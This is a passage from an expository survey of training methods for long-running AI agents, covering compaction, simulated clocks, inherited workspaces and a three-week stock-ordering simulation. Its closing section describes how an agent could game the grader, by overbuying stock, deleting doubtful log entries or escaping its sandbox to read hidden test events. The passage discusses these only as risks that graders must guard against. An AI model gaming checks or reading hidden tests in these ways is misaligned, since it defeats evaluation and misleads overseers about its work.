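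Every task starts on a fresh map, so only the note and the hidden rule persist, and the only lasting damage the agent can do is to its own note. This gives it practice with one form of accumulated state drift, since a wrong note hurts its performance on every later map. It gets no practice with stale assumptions, because the buttons never change within a sequence. If anything, the training teaches an agent to trust its notes, which would be a bad habit for one that deals with changing supplier prices. A designer could add this practice by reassigning the buttons after the second map, but Chen, Shi and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

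The design takes more computing time per attempt than ordinary training because four tasks and the note-writing between them must run in order. The researchers had to rebalance the training examples to keep learning stable, and training on two games at once was less stable than training on one. Giving each run a single total reward, as an earlier method did, failed to train the agent effectively on the lake game.

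### A fast clock and scheduled events

In most training, the environment pauses while the model thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) contrasts this with environments that keep changing while the agent reasons. Pausing suits coding, because a repository doesn't change until the agent acts.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a training set-up that measures time in tokens, using an assumed writing speed to convert the time of each future event into a number of tokens. The model can write until the next event is due, when the event enters its context and interrupts it. Tool calls return their results after a delay based on the tool's actual running time. If the model has nothing to do, it can wait, and the clock jumps to the next event. The researchers used this set-up to produce examples for supervised training, so the paper does not show what reinforcement learning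 under such a clock would achieve.

At 50 tokens a second, a message due in 40 seconds arrives after 2,000 tokens. Three weeks is equivalent to about 91 million tokens, and an agent that wrote 100,000 would use only 33 minutes of that time. Thinking time therefore hardly matters for the agent that orders parts, so the simulator only needs to jump between events, as in Vending-Bench. A token clock is more useful for obstacles that develop in seconds or minutes, such as a user correcting a request while the agent is acting on it.

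Agents may need little special training to react to events they are notified of. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) found that current models could already handle overlapping tasks and respond to new information without such training, although models trained for a particular domain sometimes did better there. This supports the laboratories' bet on general skills. But a useful simulator should combine the scheduled messages that *Gaia2* (2026) uses with changes the agent is not told about, such as a new price it discovers only by checking.

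A simulator can also vary the length of waits. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), agents used feedback from earlier waits to judge how long a slow operation would take. The software sampled the delays from a statistical distribution, so they did not include the irregular interruptions of a live computing cluster. A supplier's silence is harder to model, because the reply may depend on whether and when the agent sends a reminder.

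As in the simulated shops, a designer has to foresee every injected change. Varying the timing helps a little, since an agent that always meets a price rise on the eighth day can learn to check on the eighth day and never otherwise. How often they occur matters as well. Suppose a check costs $c$, acting on an outdated price costs $L$, and the price is out of date with probability $q$. Checking pays if

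$$c < qL.$$

With the invented rates used earlier, $q$ is 9% after the manager's two-day delay. If a simulator changes the price in half of its episodes to provide more practice, the agent learns to check whenever a check costs less than 50% of the possible loss. This is harmless if checking means opening a web page, but it produces far too many messages if checking means writing to a busy supplier. At the realistic rate, the price would rise in about 6 of every 64 tasks, which still gives the agent something to learn from, as long as the same rise occurs in every attempt at those tasks.

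### Workspaces that are already old

Pardo and colleagues' idea of randomising start states also suits software agents. An episode could begin with a nearly full disk, a nearly spent budget, or a repository containing months of someone else's careless edits.

In the earlier example, a disk takes 100 hours of work to fill. A trainer could let an agent work for 100 hours, save a copy of the machine every two hours, and start each two-hour training episode from one of the 50 copies at random. About one episode in 50 would then include the moment when the disk fills, or 20,000 in a million instead of none. The long run takes 100 hours of machine time, but only once, because the trainer can reuse the copies.

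Designers could also write the mess by hand, which takes less work but produces only the kinds of mess they think of. Copies from real runs contain the agent's own errors, including ones that nobody would invent, but they become outdated because a newer version of the model may make different mistakes. Trainers would also have to stop grading software repairs in a second sandbox, since the agent would otherwise gain nothing by clearing the disk.

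El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small model for the related job of responding to another agent that has already strayed from its task. The model starts from that agent's record, and a separate detector suggests where the trouble began. The model then works backwards through the steps, lists what the agent changed, judges which changes can be undone, and decides whether to rewind the agent or call a person. The reward combines automatic checks of the answer's format with a judge model's assessment of its content.

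This trains diagnosis more than repair, because the small model reads a record and never works in the damaged environment. Rewinding is safe only if the agent changed nothing outside its own messages, so the system calls a person whenever it finds such a change. The stock agent's important mistakes are usually orders, so a person would handle nearly all of those mistakes. El Hamraoui and colleagues plan to have the system correct reversible changes automatically.

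The returns in *Connect the Dots* suggest a way to teach an agent to avoid making a mess as well as to clean one up. A trainer could start an episode in the workspace left by an earlier one and count the later episode's success towards the earlier one's return. The agent would then have a reason to leave the workspace tidy, but the two episodes would have to run one after the other.

### One task across several context windows

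Training can also include compaction, which exposes agents to one kind of resource exhaustion, running out of context, at full scale. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the agent summarized its work and continued from the summary and usually its last two turns. It could do this up to three times, so a run could extend to about four windows.

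Summary quality affects how often the agent succeeds. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the summaries, success on software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They therefore train the agent to write its own summaries. Each summary receives the same reward as the rest of the run, based on whether the task succeeded, because a designer who rewarded summaries separately would have to guess which details will matter.

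This raises a problem of credit. The trainer treats each stretch between summaries as a separate example, and if each one ended with the final reward, the earliest would appear much closer to the outcome than it was. Li and colleagues multiply the credit for a token in stretch $s$ by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in later stretches, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ control how quickly credit fades with distance. They set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ very close to 1 for long responses. If the response length that sets $\lambda$ is 100,000 tokens, a summary followed by 75,000 more keeps about 61% of its credit. An early mistake therefore still counts, unlike in the earlier example with a discount of 0.99.

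The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two open models. All the tests allowed compaction.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, software repairs | GLM-4.7-Flash, command line | GLM-4.5-Air, software repairs | GLM-4.5-Air, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, but no learning from summary text | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
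| With compaction and learning from summary text | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on software repairs to 52.5% when it worked in a single window, but the same model scored 48.2% with compaction on. Like the models that Nie and colleagues trained with one view of their tables, it did worse when the harness presented its work differently than it had in training. Compaction helped the larger model even without special training.

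The gains from the full method are moderate. On a sample of 200 software repair tasks, the larger model's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is 3.9 points, or about eight tasks. The method also beat a model trained with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, which scored 64.0% on software repairs, so a longer window alone does not explain the advantage. Li and colleagues report that the method is already used to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, so at least one developer has moved beyond recipes that end an attempt when the window is full.

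Other methods differ in what manages the context and whether training covers that job. *ReSum* (2025) has a separate tool write the summaries and gives every stretch of a run the same outcome reward. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for research agents that may call tools hundreds of times, leaves the summary text out of training. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains an outside model to manage the context and leaves the agent unchanged. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes SUPO, an earlier method that trains the agent to write its own summaries, using comparisons between groups of attempts. In Li and colleagues' tests, a version of SUPO improved the larger model by 2 points on software repairs and not at all on command-line tasks.

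Splitting a run into pieces also brings back the weighting problem that Pu and colleagues described. According to *Glasseek*, this favours runs with many summaries. When Li and colleagues averaged within each piece, their method lost nearly all of its gain.

Summaries can also hurt performance. In a test with a small model on school arithmetic, *Agent-R1* (2025) found that keeping only recent text worked better than model-written summaries, which lost information. The paper cautions against generalising from this result, and *ACM* (2026) adds that the effects of context management become measurable only once an agent is strong enough to sustain long runs on hard tasks. Summaries can also increase the computation needed for training. *ECHO* (2026) found that training with them led to more turns, longer answers and more time spent generating those answers. *FoldAct* (2025) explains that the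 trainer has to process each distinct summarised context separately, and reduces this computation by learning from only a sample of the turns.

Training through compaction also exposes an agent to accumulated state drift, because an error or omission in a summary affects everything that follows. But the exposure is brief, since runs in the comparison of summary writers averaged about one compaction each, while a job of several days might need dozens. The sandbox also still starts clean, and no one else changes anything in it.

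### Learning from deployed agents

Deployment includes every obstacle at its natural speed, even those no designer foresaw. Hou and colleagues distinguish adaptation that persists after a task from extra computation, such as a longer search, that improves one answer without changing the system.

Updating a model's weights from its experience in deployment is difficult for several reasons, the most basic of which is Patel's point that the feedback can't be repeated. The single-attempt training that Li and colleagues use may help, because it relies on a critic (a learned value function) and so doesn't need a group of identical attempts. But the critic's estimates would be least reliable for rare, slow obstacles, which it would seldom have seen.

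The outcome also arrives late. When the goods come after three weeks, the developer may already have replaced the model that ordered them. Someone then has to decide whether the order was good, and the agent's exploration costs real money. Repeated updates can also damage more than a model's old skills. In a benchmark that Hou and colleagues review, training on one new task after another weakened a model's safety training and its ability to follow instructions. Some of the loss measured in such cases is recoverable.

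Developers could instead take obstacles from deployment logs. A price rise or a contradictory message in a real log can become a scheduled event in a simulator, where a trainer can repeat it as often as necessary. This weakens the objection about foresight, because the designer has to notice the event but no longer has to imagine it. The replay is still incomplete, because the log records only how the supplier answered the agent's actual messages, and somebody has to guess how the supplier would have answered different ones.

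### Three weeks in two hours

These methods can be combined. In one design, the stock-ordering agent does three weeks of simulated work in a two-hour episode, so the simulated clock runs on average 252 times as fast as real time. The harness wakes the agent every morning and about nine other times, which makes about 30 sessions of around four minutes each. The agent keeps only its notes and order log between sessions, and it must compact its history at least once during the episode.

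The agent inherits a predecessor's workspace. The log lists 1,000 units of part B as on order for $3,000, but the call to that supplier timed out and the order never arrived. Part B takes ten days to deliver and will run out on day 14. The agent has $13,000 to spend.

| Simulated day | Event | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part A falls below its safety stock, and the log contains the false order for part B | Accumulated state drift |
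| 1 | Suppliers quote for 1,000 units of part A, the cheapest at $4 each, and the agent asks the manager for approval | None |
| 2 | The cheapest supplier raises its price to $5 without telling the agent | Changing circumstances |
| 3 | The manager approves the order on the basis of the $4 quote | Stale assumption |
| 3 | The agent's order call times out after the supplier has accepted it | Accumulated state drift, if the agent logs it wrongly or orders twice |
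| 8 | The supplier asks a question and will not ship until it gets an answer | Changing circumstances |
| 12 | The manager asks for 400 more units of part A | Changing circumstances, and resource exhaustion if money is short |
| 14 | Part B runs out unless the agent found the false entry by day 4 | Accumulated state drift |
| 17 | An expected dispatch notice fails to arrive | Changing circumstances |
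| 21 | The agent's part of the episode ends | None |

The events depend on one another. A careful agent spends $3,000 on part B, $5,000 on part A and $2,000 on the extra units, which leaves $3,000. An agent that repeats the timed-out order on day 3 spends another $5,000 and has nothing left on day 12. The effect of its mistake appears nine simulated days later, but after only about 50 minutes of machine time.

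Part A takes three weeks to deliver, so it would arrive after the agent has stopped. The simulator can continue without the agent until day 45 and then score the result, so that unfinished orders and false records still lower the score. The extra simulation takes seconds and removes much of the incentive to neglect the last few days. Some versions of the episode should contain no price rise or false entry, because an agent that finds a fault every time will learn to search for one regardless of the consequences.

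All attempts at one version should use the same schedule. Scripted suppliers make the attempts easy to compare but can't answer unexpected questions. A language model playing the supplier can answer them, but it may be more lenient in one attempt than in another.

The design covers the obstacles unevenly.

| Obstacle | Covered faithfully | Covered in reduced form | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
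| Accumulated state drift | A false entry that affects later orders | Build-up of the agent's own errors, over 30 sessions only | Faults that need many hours of running software, such as memory leaks |
| Stale assumption | A price that changed while the agent waited for approval | Outdated knowledge about people, such as a new manager's preferences | Facts that the simulator does not represent |
| Resource exhaustion | A full context window | A budget that runs out because of an earlier mistake | A disk that fills over weeks, or an expired password |
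| Changing circumstances | A revised request | A supplier's questions and silences, in a limited range | Anything the designer did not foresee |

A grader would compare the agent's log with the simulator's record of orders, count the days on which a part ran out, and add up the spending. An agent could game each of these checks. It could avoid shortages by buying a year's stock, so unsold parts must carry a cost. It could also delete doubtful entries from its log, so a missing order must count as an error. Garg warns that an agent may escape its sandbox and read hidden tests, which here would mean reading the file that lists the coming events. He recommends that a judge with read-only access to the environment inspect the agent's actions as well as the result.

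Garg also warns against the opposite fault of accepting only one route. An agent might persuade the supplier on day 1 to hold its price for a week, and so not need to check again on day 3. A grader that required a second check would penalize the better solution. For mistakes that spoil everything after them, Garg suggests conditional credit, which accepts the earlier mistake and grades the later work on that basis. This would give a more informative score to an agent that chose a poor supplier but handled the order well. It would suit the false entry for part B less well, since that obstacle is meant to teach that an uncorrected error has serious consequences.

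Garg's company tests its grading with what it calls gold, no-op and variance tests. For this episode, a designer could test a scripted agent that handles every event well and another that does nothing, then grade the same finished run several times. If the idle agent scored nearly as high as the one that handled events well, or the repeated scores differed widely, an agent would learn little from the reward, however realistic the three weeks were.
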